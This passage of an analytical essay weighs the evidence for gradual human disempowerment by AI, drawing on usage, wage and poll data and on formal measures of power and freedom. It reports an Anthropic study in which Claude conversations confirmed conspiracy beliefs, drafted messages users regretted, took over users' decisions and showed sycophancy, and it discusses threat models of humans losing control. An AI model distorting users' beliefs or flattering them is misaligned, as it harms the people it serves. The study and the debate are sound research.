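| Productivity grows at its long-run average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these ratios are close to one. If the five observations were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.4 in favour of disempowerment over the benign account, and about the same over slow change. The observations overlap, however, so 1.4 is too high for the comparison with the benign account. When pay stagnates while productivity grows by about 2 per cent, we would expect labour's share to fall whichever account is true. Counting the stagnant pay and the record low in labour's share as one piece of evidence lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

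Much stronger evidence against slow change could arrive within a few years. If three quarters of firms used AI and productivity grew by 5 per cent a year for several years, the slow-change account would be hard to defend, but this evidence would barely change the odds of disempowerment relative to beneficial automation.

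## What does it show that users are satisfied?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, and found that users approved more often of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. People therefore may not complain when AI systems take decisions out of their hands, and their satisfaction may be no better evidence about influence than adoption or wages.

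### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure him to rank economic needs above a forest he cares about. Or he might be short of time and submit a public comment, drafted by the chatbot, that misstates his view. Under this definition, relying on others is not disempowering in itself. For example, patients defer to doctors, and a sailor with GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

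A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to one of these distortions. They took 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, or a user might let the chatbot make decisions in many parts of their life. Over 95 per cent of the grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

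Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. Anthropic estimates that it appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which might prefer low estimates. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

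Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

Nobody knows why the share rose. Users rated more conversations about personal matters, though the share also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the increase took several months. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or the models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so users had less reason to complain about technical work and personal conversations made up more of the sample.

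Even a genuine rise would concern individuals' judgement, whereas the disempowerment account is about how far people can change what institutions do. Someone who lets Claude write all her messages to her boyfriend still has a vote that counts as much as anyone's, while a well-informed citizen with firm values may have no effect on a ministry that runs on AI. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

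They do suggest how one might lead to the other. People who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone, and if their work reflects their values less, much of the economy and culture will too. But the study found the most potential for distortion in private life and little in technical work, so there is little evidence that this has started. Its results are perhaps 1.1 times as likely under the disempowerment account as under the benign one, which also allows for some people trusting a chatbot too much.

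### Approval and regret

Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8 per cent of all rated conversations. Approval was above this baseline in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some conversations also showed signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. Approval of these conversations was well below the baseline when the distortion affected value judgements or actions, but not when it affected beliefs.

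| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

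The frequencies come from the December sample, and the approval ratings come from conversations that users chose to rate. The frequencies of actual distortion are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

In about 50 cases, users sent lovers, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many were soon sorry, saying things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted stories. Some ended relationships or lost money, but most went on believing them.

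The difference is probably whether people found out about the harm. A man whose girlfriend blocks him after he sends a message the chatbot wrote for him knows that something went wrong. Someone who wrongly concludes that his neighbours are spying on him may regard the chatbot as the only one who takes him seriously, and rate it highly. Approval is therefore least reliable when a user doesn't know that his beliefs are wrong. Regret is an imperfect guide too, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves.

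The higher approval of risky conversations is uncertain evidence of what users want. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may feel more strongly about Claude than other users. The gap appeared in every topic the researchers checked, so a shift towards personal subjects doesn't explain it. Timing might explain part of it, because approval of all rated conversations rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, while risky conversations became more common. If risky conversations were twice as common from June 2025 as before, their approval would average about 80.7 per cent, nearly a point above the baseline, even if users in any given month liked them no more than other conversations.

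### Why approval tends to be high anyway

Even a perfect measure of approval would reveal little about influence, because companies select for approval. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a chatbot, five that help users make up their own minds and five that decide for them. In both groups, approval ranges from 60 to 85 per cent, depending on things like speed and tone. The company releases a version with the highest score, so the public gets a chatbot with 85 per cent approval whichever group it came from. If users slightly prefer to have decisions made for them, the company will release a version that does so, without anyone there intending to weaken people's judgement.

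Training can have a similar effect within a single system. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and use the choices to train a preference model, which predicts what people will like. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Most of the data record what people like at the time, not what they think a month later.

Sharma and colleagues tested how a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless behaviour would affect disempowering answers. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude, and picked out those the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So training on these scores would not obviously make the problem worse, but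 it would not correct it either.

In one prompt, a tired user with a report due has not eaten by the afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both sample answers tell the user to stop and eat, but one adds that the user knows the situation best. The preference model gave a higher score to the other answer, which only gave instructions. The researchers counted that answer as disempowering, which seems harsh, since the user had asked the chatbot to decide and the advice was sensible. They acknowledge that their automated grader was noisy and sometimes classified answers with identical advice differently because of such phrases alone.

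Developers also train chatbots on examples based on written principles, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. A company could accept slightly lower approval so that its users think for themselves. But few companies will keep selling a chatbot that people dislike, so high approval is likely under both the disempowerment and benign accounts. Its likelihood ratio is therefore near one, which means it does little to tell them apart.

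Ratings would be more informative if companies collected them twice. A user could rate a message drafted by a chatbot the same day, and again three months later, when she knows how things turned out. A large drop would suggest that her first rating was a poor guide to what she wanted. But even the second rating would only concern her own decision, so it would not show whether people could still change the policies of the company that made the chatbot.

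### Satisfied users and worried citizens

People who like using a chatbot may still dislike what AI is doing to the country. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults in October 2026, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, but 57 per cent said it was bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* also reports that 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

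People have become more worried about AI even though they use it more. According to *Polls* (2026), a blog post that quotes a news report on a Pew survey, 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, but only 16 per cent expect AI to have a positive effect on society. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

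Satisfied users are also unrepresentative of the public. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47 per cent of Americans expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society from AI. The figure was 62 per cent among those who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves. A company that surveys only its customers will miss many of the people who like AI least. It is also uncertain whether most users are content. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in a September poll, more people expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives.

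In another October poll, by AP-NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take over his route: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

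Theusch may be right about his own position, but feeling powerless is weak evidence that someone has lost influence. One truck driver could not have stopped the spread of containers or motorways either. The benign account also predicts that people will worry when a technology changes quickly, and the slow-change account predicts worry if people believe exaggerated forecasts. The polls do make it harder to claim that people are already too comfortable to notice a problem, although the cheap goods that Duvenaud predicted have not arrived yet.

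The surveys are more useful as a record of what people want. In the October poll for ABC News, two thirds of Americans, including 54 per cent of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. As with the voters and their dirty rivers, if the public strongly wanted regulation and policy still didn't change for years, that would be better evidence of disempowerment than the worry itself. Even before AI, though, governments often ignored what the public wanted.

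### Would people pay for everyone to stop?

People can value a product, and keep using it, while wishing that nobody had it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Economists usually measure a product's value to someone by the least money she would accept to give it up while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students how much they would pay to have everyone, themselves included, leave the platform.

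By the usual measure, the platforms made students better off, but the overall effect was negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off a platform while others use it. In the earlier working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), a paper about a related problem, describes the trap as one in which people join a platform to avoid social exclusion, even if it makes them worse off, and could undo the loss only by leaving together.

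Real money gives people a reason to answer such questions honestly. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), a related study, participants saw a list of payments and chose for each whether they would give up Instagram for a month in return. The researchers randomly picked one participant in a hundred and one payment from the list. That participant received the money if she had accepted that payment and kept her account inactive for the month. Someone willing to leave for $30 cannot raise the payment by holding out for $60, and she might miss one she would have been glad to take.

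Researchers could ask the same pair of questions about AI. Suppose 100 graduates compete for ten jobs, each worth $5,000 to whoever gets it, and all of them pay $20 for a month of a chatbot that polishes their applications. Each has a 10 per cent chance of a job, but a graduate who gave up the chatbot alone would have a 2 per cent chance. She would lose $400 on average and save $20, so she would have to be paid $380 to stop. An economist who added up all 100 graduates' answers would value the chatbot at $38,000 to the group. But if everyone stopped, each graduate would still have a 10 per cent chance and would save $20. The group would therefore be $2,000 better off without the chatbot, assuming that polished applications do not help employers choose better.

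By contrast, a patient who uses AI to translate letters from her hospital gets much the same benefit whatever other people do, so she would want about the same payment to stop using it alone as to stop along with everyone else.

Under the disempowerment account, traps like the graduates' are fairly likely, because competition pushes people into using AI, as it did the hammer manufacturer who would rather have kept his staff. Under the benign account, most people would probably want payment in both cases, since a general halt would also take away cheap goods and better services. For the same reason, many people who were losing influence might still want to keep AI. The probabilities in the table are judgments about what a future survey of several competitive professions would find.

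| Typical answer | Disempowerment | Benign | Slow change | Ratio to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants payment to stop alone, would pay for everyone to stop | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| Wants payment in both cases | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Cares little either way | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The second question would be hard to make credible. Researchers might get one group of students to leave Instagram together, but they could not switch off AI in every law firm in a country. They could start with closed groups, such as the entrants for an essay prize or sales teams competing for the same bonus. The answers would also depend on what people had grown used to and whether they thought of distant benefits, such as new medicines, that they would lose in a general halt.

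A trap would be only slight evidence of disempowerment, because people can fall into one while keeping plenty of influence. Cyclists may all prefer a race without doping even though none can stop alone without falling behind, and a rule with proper testing can solve the problem. Similarly, if most members of a profession wanted to limit the use of AI, obtained a rule and saw it work, that would point towards beneficial automation. If they wanted a limit for years but every attempt failed because firms that used AI more freely took their business, that would be considerably stronger evidence of disempowerment than the trap alone.

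## Does the claim that disempowerment feels fine make it untestable?

Supporters of the disempowerment account expect people to enjoy cheap goods and like their chatbots while they lose influence. A critic could object that such a hypothesis can never lose. If people are angry about AI, they must be losing control, and if they are happy, they must be losing control without noticing. In steps, the objection runs as follows:

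1. The disempowerment account predicts that people will be content in the early years.
2. The benign account predicts the same.
3. Contentment and prosperity are all that anyone can observe in the near term.
4. So no near-term observation can tell the two accounts apart.

Critics have made similar complaints about other forecasts of AI catastrophe. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that current training methods will produce AI systems with alien goals, which will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The critics agree that demanding direct evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, but they object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

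Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the probability of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662, Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six, and anyone with the same records could check his calculation.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AIs to have alien goals, so neither complaint applies to it directly. But it is fair to ask what the hypothesis predicts about the years before lock-in.

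### The weakest premise

It is only partly true that the disempowerment account predicts contentment. Duvenaud expects voters to feel better represented for a while. But in the same interview with Wiblin, he expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then fail, which he thinks will frustrate voters "every time". He also imagines 30 or 40 per cent of people having so much free time that the state would collapse if it tolerated all their protests. *Why do we need social singularity?* also predicts organised conflict over AI. The benign account doesn't guarantee contentment either, since people can grow richer and still resent losing work they were proud of.

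Even if both accounts made contentment equally likely, other evidence might still distinguish them. The objection therefore rests mainly on the premise that people can observe only contentment and prosperity, which is the easiest premise to reject. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so doctors measure it with a cuff rather than relying on how patients feel. Similarly, researchers could test whether staff reject bad work from an AI system, whether an agency can take back a task it has delegated, and whether policy changes when voters' wishes do.

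Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to detect and quantify disempowerment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite worry to the critic's, and asks in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* what anyone would do if the measurements showed a problem.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recommend replacing the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe with narrower ones. Researchers could estimate how often people detect a specified failure while they can still respond effectively, how often they then manage to intervene, and how often an institution recovers from a disruption. Results from today's systems might not carry over to more capable ones, but they would be evidence about steps the disempowerment account depends on.

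No such test could detect a more extreme version of the account. Auditors might come to rely on AI systems to design their checks and interpret the results, so that every check came out well until after lock-in. Before lock-in, no observation could distinguish this version from the benign account, and the critic would be right that it is untestable. But it requires all the assumptions of the ordinary version and also requires every independent check to miss the disempowerment, so it should be given a lower prior probability.

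### How much would contentment count?

The disempowerment account combines versions that differ about how people will feel. People lose influence without minding or noticing in a masked version, but notice and resent it in a felt version. Suppose the two are equally probable, and researchers decide in advance what survey result in 2035 would count as contentment. If contentment has a probability of 0.9 under the masked version and 0.3 under the felt version, its probability under the whole account is the average, 0.6, compared with 0.9 under the benign account.

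The likelihood ratio for contentment is then 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67, so contentment is weak evidence for the benign account. The ratio for discontent is 0.4 / 0.1, or 4, so discontent is more informative and favours disempowerment. The table shows the effect on the estimate of someone who starts with a 20 per cent probability of disempowerment and leaves slow change aside.

| Hypothesis | Before the survey | If people are content | If people are discontented |
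|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment, masked version | 10% | 10.7% | 6.25% |
| Disempowerment, felt version | 10% | 3.6% | 43.75% |
| Disempowerment, both versions | 20% | 14.3% | 50% |
| Benign account | 80% | 85.7% | 50% |

A survey that finds people content lowers the probability of the disempowerment account from 20 per cent to 14. The masked version, in which disempowerment feels fine, now makes up three quarters of that 14 per cent, but its own probability has hardly risen. The survey therefore does little to vindicate its supporters, even though they were right about how people would feel.

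Each further survey that found people contented would shift the estimate less than the last. Even if the surveys were independent of one another once the version was known, a second would bring the combined ratio to 0.56 and a third to 0.52. The ratio could never fall below 0.5, because contentment can rule out the felt version but is no evidence against the masked one. Someone who began at 20 per cent would therefore never fall below about 11 per cent, however many decades of contentment followed. The critic is right that contentment alone cannot refute the masked version.

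A supporter could avoid losing any ground by putting all the weight on the masked version from the beginning, but would then gain nothing from discontent:

| Weight on the masked version | Ratio if content | Ratio if discontented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 7.0 |
| Half | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Nine tenths | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

People have to choose the weights before they see the survey. If someone gives the versions equal weight, sees a contented public and then claims to have meant the masked version all along, they have avoided the loss by changing the hypothesis.

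The ratio of 4 also depends heavily on discontent having a probability of only 0.1 under the benign account. If people often resent rapid change even when they keep plenty of control, 0.3 might be fairer, and the ratio would fall to 1.3. In the American polls of 2026, many people approve of AI for themselves and fear it for society. Those answers would be hard to classify as either contentment or discontent, which is a reason to define contentment before looking at the results.

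### Nobody can count both results as support

Before the 2035 survey, the person in the example gives contentment an overall probability of 0.84 and discontent 0.16. If she weights her two possible later probabilities by how likely she is to reach them, she gets:

(0.84 × 14.3%) + (0.16 × 50%) = 12% + 8% = 20%

This is exactly where she started. The result, known as conservation of expected evidence, follows from the rules of probability whatever numbers she chooses. If she expected her probability to end up at 25 per cent on average, it should already be 25 per cent. So if discontent would raise her probability for disempowerment, contentment has to lower it. Here contentment is likely and would lower it slightly, while discontent is unlikely and would raise it a lot.

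A commentator who treats workers' anger as a sign of disempowerment, and later treats their contentment as a sign of it too, is therefore making a mistake, whether or not AI is disempowering people. So is an optimist who cites happy users as proof that automation is going well but dismisses unhappy ones as people who always fear new machines.

The rule also limits what a critic can conclude from untestability. If no observation before 2035 could separate the two accounts, neither would have been tested against the other, so the critic couldn't accept the benign one by default. People would have to compare the arguments for each, asking for example whether states granted rights because they needed workers, and whether competition drives out firms that keep people in charge.

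A claim that disempowerment is permanent is easier to disprove than to prove because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to recover within a limited period doesn't show that a loss is permanent. Suppose a city hands its housing allocation to an AI system and later wants it back. If the city succeeds, its loss of control wasn't permanent. If it fails for ten years, it might still succeed in the eleventh. Repeated failures would make the disempowerment account more probable, but they wouldn't prove that the city could never regain control.

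### Does masking follow from the mechanism?

A hypothesis loses credibility if its supporters add an assumption only to explain away a failed prediction. But Kulveit and colleagues warned in the original paper that growth might hide the loss of economic power, well before the 2026 polls and adoption figures appeared, so they didn't add masking to explain those results away.

The rest of the account, if true, also gives a reason to expect masking. A company that sells AI has to please its customers to keep them, but it doesn't have to preserve their ability to manage without it. Competition can therefore produce both approval and dependence. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a similar process inside organisations, called "capability masking", in which visible savings hide a loss of human skill. For example, a bank that stops hiring junior programmers sees the saving in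 this year's accounts, but it may discover only a decade later that it has no experienced programmers left who can judge the AI's work.

However, this reasoning applies much better to customers and managers than to others. The hammer manufacturer's customers get cheaper hammers, while his staff lose their jobs and know it. The competition that pleases buyers could also leave many people with a grievance, which is why Duvenaud expects frustrated voters as well as satisfied ones. Disempowerment would be masked only if those people received enough money, entertainment or hope to stop minding. That could happen, but it is a further assumption about politics and psychology.

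The prediction is also vague about time. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that there might be "a long period where things are kind of OK", and he described the later stages as fuzzy and far in the future. Unless supporters say how long the good years should last, another good year can't count against the prediction. They could fix this by naming a date by which some loss of influence should be measurable.

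Barnett and colleagues compare the reasoning they criticise to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. A generous colleague and one plotting to poison everyone would both bring cookies, but nobody should find the plot plausible without specific evidence. The comparison works well against anyone who treats contentment itself as a sign of danger. It works less well against Kulveit and colleagues, who claim that competition rewards firms for removing people from decisions. Their claim doesn't involve a hidden plan, and researchers can check whether competition has this effect.

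Giving masking about half the weight seems reasonable, because it follows fairly naturally from competition for customers, but the account also contains good reasons to expect anger.

The charge of untestability is a stronger objection to high confidence in the conclusion. According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. The figure includes faster takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. Data on prices, wages and satisfaction can't justify a number that high, so most of that confidence has to come from theory.

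### Would the difference appear in time?

The two accounts predict very different eventual outcomes, at least if people lose basic necessities or freedoms. But the shortage of land or energy that Duvenaud fears could arrive with little warning. Suppose machines use a thousandth of the energy that people could make available, and their use doubles every two years. They would use about half of it after 18 years and need all of it two years later. A family that judged the danger by its electricity bill might notice very little for most of that time.

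Duvenaud suspects that people might irreversibly lose political power before the shortage, in which case hardship would come too late to serve as a warning.

Mowshowitz also distinguishes the moment when humanity has no way out from the moment when people die. He quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who guessed that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20, which would put five to 19 years between them. Mowshowitz finds the timeline plausible and adds that the point of no return might already have passed. These are guesses without a model behind them, and nobody has shown that control will be lost so soon. But with estimates like these, someone could expect the loss of control to come long before any visible disaster.

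Relative disempowerment might never bring hardship. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise define permanent disempowerment in a way that allows people to survive and prosper. If hardship never comes, only evidence about people's influence could distinguish disempowerment from beneficial automation, because living standards would not fall in either case.

The timing of that evidence matters, but so does people's ability to act on it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people have a lot of influence now but are not very good at coordinating. He expects their influence to shrink while AI improves everyone's ability to coordinate, and he doesn't know which change will come first. If better coordination arrives early, citizens might use it to keep their influence, but if they have already lost most of that influence, machines might coordinate without them.

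Detecting a loss of influence in 2030 might lead to a remedy if an agency still employed people who could do the delegated work and a legislature could still change the rules. By 2045 those options might be gone, and the same test result might only help explain why the loss could not be remedied.

### When is it worth acting before the evidence separates?

People sometimes have good reason to guard against a hypothesis that they can't yet test. Let p be the probability of disempowerment, L the size of the loss if it happens, r the share of that loss that a precaution would prevent on average, and C the cost of the precaution. Taking it is worthwhile if:

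p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L)

A welfare office could delegate its decisions to AI but keep a trained team to handle a few hundred claims a month by hand. In a made-up example, disempowerment would cause a country a loss of 1,000 units, and keeping such teams in all its welfare offices would cost 10 units and prevent half of that loss. The precaution would be worthwhile if the probability of disempowerment was above 2 per cent. Someone who put that probability at 14 per cent after a survey found people content should still support the precaution.

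Other precautions would sacrifice much of what makes automation attractive. A law requiring a doctor to approve every medical decision by AI might delay treatment for millions of people. Let B be the benefits that a precaution gives up if the benign account is true. People would then lose B with a probability of 1 − p, and the condition becomes:

p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > (C + B) / (r × L + B)

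If the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises steeply as the forgone benefits increase. The last three columns apply the threshold to the probabilities from the survey example.

| Benefits forgone | Threshold | At 14%, after contentment | At 20%, before the survey | At 50%, after discontent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 100 | 18% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
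| 200 | 30% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 500 | 51% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The calculation ignores benefits that a precaution would also delay if the disempowerment account were true. Including them would raise the thresholds further.

Waiting for better evidence can be sensible if it will arrive soon and lock-in is far away. But precautions may become less effective as people lose the skills and powers needed to carry them out, and waiting could then raise the probability needed to justify acting. If delay halved the share of the loss prevented, from 0.5 to 0.25, that threshold would rise from 30 per cent to 47 in the row with 200 units of forgone benefits.

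A large imagined loss can easily dominate the decision. If L were 100,000 instead of 1,000, a precaution that gave up benefits of 500 would be worthwhile at a probability of only about 1 per cent. People could use the same reasoning to justify giving up large benefits to guard against almost any disaster they could describe. But the forgone benefits can be enormous too, since a long delay could mean that many people die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. If the forgone benefits were 50,000, the threshold would return to about 50 per cent.

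Nobody can check a probability of disempowerment the way Londoners could have checked Graunt's figures, so it is more honest to give a range than a single number. Someone who puts the probability at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent could both support keeping trained staff in the welfare office, but with 200 units of benefits at stake, they would disagree about the medical law.

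## If people stay content, what is the difference?

The rule for taking precautions was based on the assumption that disempowerment would make a country 1,000 units worse off. But if people stayed rich and content for ever, we could reasonably ask what they had lost. That question is separate from whether we could use evidence to tell their situation apart from beneficial automation. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for anyone, could see proof that people had lost all influence and not mind. Someone who prizes self-government could care a great deal about such a loss without being able to check whether it had happened.

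### What if people wanted something else?

A town has an empty field that could become a park, a market or new homes. The residents will all come to want the same option, and each of the three is equally likely. In world A, the AI system that plans the town builds whichever they want. In world B, it always builds a park.

Suppose they want a park. They get one in both worlds, and a survey finds everybody satisfied. The worlds differ only in what would have happened if the residents had wanted something else. If getting what they want counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the averages over their possible wants are:

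World A: (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1

World B: (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3

So the residents have influence over the field in world A and none in world B. The example also suggests two refinements to the definition of influence. First, outcomes have to change in the direction people want. A planner that built homes whenever residents wanted a market, and a market whenever they wanted homes, would react to every change of mind and still average 1/3. Second, the change in wants has to come from outside the system. A planner that could talk residents into wanting a park could score 1 even if the residents had no influence. The political theorist Steven Lukes would call this kind of persuasion a form of power.

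### A formal measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity they call POWER, which works in much the same way. They wanted to know whether AI systems would tend to seek power, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests trying it on people. POWER is how well an agent could do from its present situation, averaged over a range of goals:

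POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the present state of the world, and R is a goal that gives every state a reward. V\* is the total reward the agent would collect by pursuing that goal as well as possible. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

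In the town, each goal gives a reward of 1 to one use of the field and 0 to everything else. If the planner builds at the next step and the result stays in place, world A's residents can collect the reward at every later step whichever goal they have, so their POWER is 1. World B's residents can do so for only one goal in three, so theirs is 1/3.

These figures depend on which goals are averaged. If each use of the field has a random reward between 0 and 1, world B scores 1/2, because even a park nobody chose has some value on average, and world A scores 3/4. If residents will certainly always want a park, both worlds score 1. A defender of world B could therefore remove the difference by insisting that people's wants will never change.

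Turner and colleagues give a partial answer. They prove that if one state offers a copy of all the useful options in another, then across all the ways of swapping rewards between outcomes, the first state is better at least as often as it is worse. But they acknowledge that some of those arrangements may be more likely than others, so anyone using the measure still has to judge what people might come to want.

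POWER can also count options that people cannot use. Every reader could take some sequence of actions that ends in buying a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that every reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore replace the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. Their example has five possible final outcomes, and reaching two of them takes one exact action out of an enormous number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy outcomes scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6.

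People could therefore lose power just by forgetting things. If world A's residents could get a market or homes only by requesting them in a technical language nobody in town still understood, they would be no better off than world B's residents. An audit of the town's formal rules would miss this, because residents would still have the right to ask.

The formula is also limited because it describes a single agent. If half the residents wanted homes and the other half wanted a market, no planner could satisfy everyone. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that such disagreement limits the best anyone can hope for, but that this was already true before AI. The town as a whole could also score highly even if only the mayor ever got his way.

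### The kindly master

In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, Pettit (2009) compares choices to doors, which helps explain what might be wrong with world B. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is free if the door she pushes is open, so world B's residents are free as long as they want a park. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by ceasing to want to leave, so he required every door to be open. Pettit thinks even this is not enough if the doors are open only because a door-keeper happens to like the person choosing. Otherwise, she could make herself freer by flattering him, which Pettit considers absurd.

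The classic illustration is a slave with a kindly master, an example Pettit traces to the Romans in an interview with the magazine Persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a master who may whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. One slave learns to read his master's moods and suffers less and less interference. His life improves, but few people would say he is becoming free.

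In a hypothetical world C, a company runs the planner and builds whatever residents want, but could stop doing so at any time. If the company turned hostile, it would build only parks. In world A, the residents control the planner, so the company's attitude makes no difference.

| | Residents want a park, company friendly | Average over wants, company friendly | Average over wants, company hostile |
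|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| World C | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Pettit considers the residents of world C unfree even though they would get whatever they asked for. The benign account relies partly on loyal AI advisers, but if an adviser's maker can retrain it at will, its users are in the same position as those residents. Delegation need not make people unfree. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over her, but she controls how he uses it. A town that could take back its planning on a month's notice would have similar control.

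Critics reply that Pettit is really describing how secure people are from interference. On their view, if the company were almost certain to stay friendly, world C would be almost as good as world A. Pettit answers that someone with a reliably benevolent master still has a master. His answer is most convincing where the goodwill could plausibly end, as it might when a company changes owners over several decades.

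### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could make someone feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. If only experience mattered, people would have no reason to refuse it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites one study in which 84 per cent of participants were against plugging in, and another, using a shorter version of the scenario, in which 71 per cent were. Some of them may simply have disliked leaving the life they knew.

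The park that contented people in world B enjoy is real, unlike the experiences in Nozick's experience machine. A closer comparison is his "result machine", which has real effects in the world. According to *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick’s “The Experience Machine”*, he thought people would refuse that too, because they want to "live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". But this objection would also apply to world A if AI did all the designing and building there, because it is about doing things oneself, and people could lose that while keeping every vote and veto.

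### Learning to want less

The residents of world B might want a park because parks are all they have ever been able to get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived all their lives may learn to be satisfied with very little, which makes their satisfaction a poor measure of how well they live. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who did not protest about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. Similarly, people who grew up with AI systems making most public decisions might never think of wanting a say.

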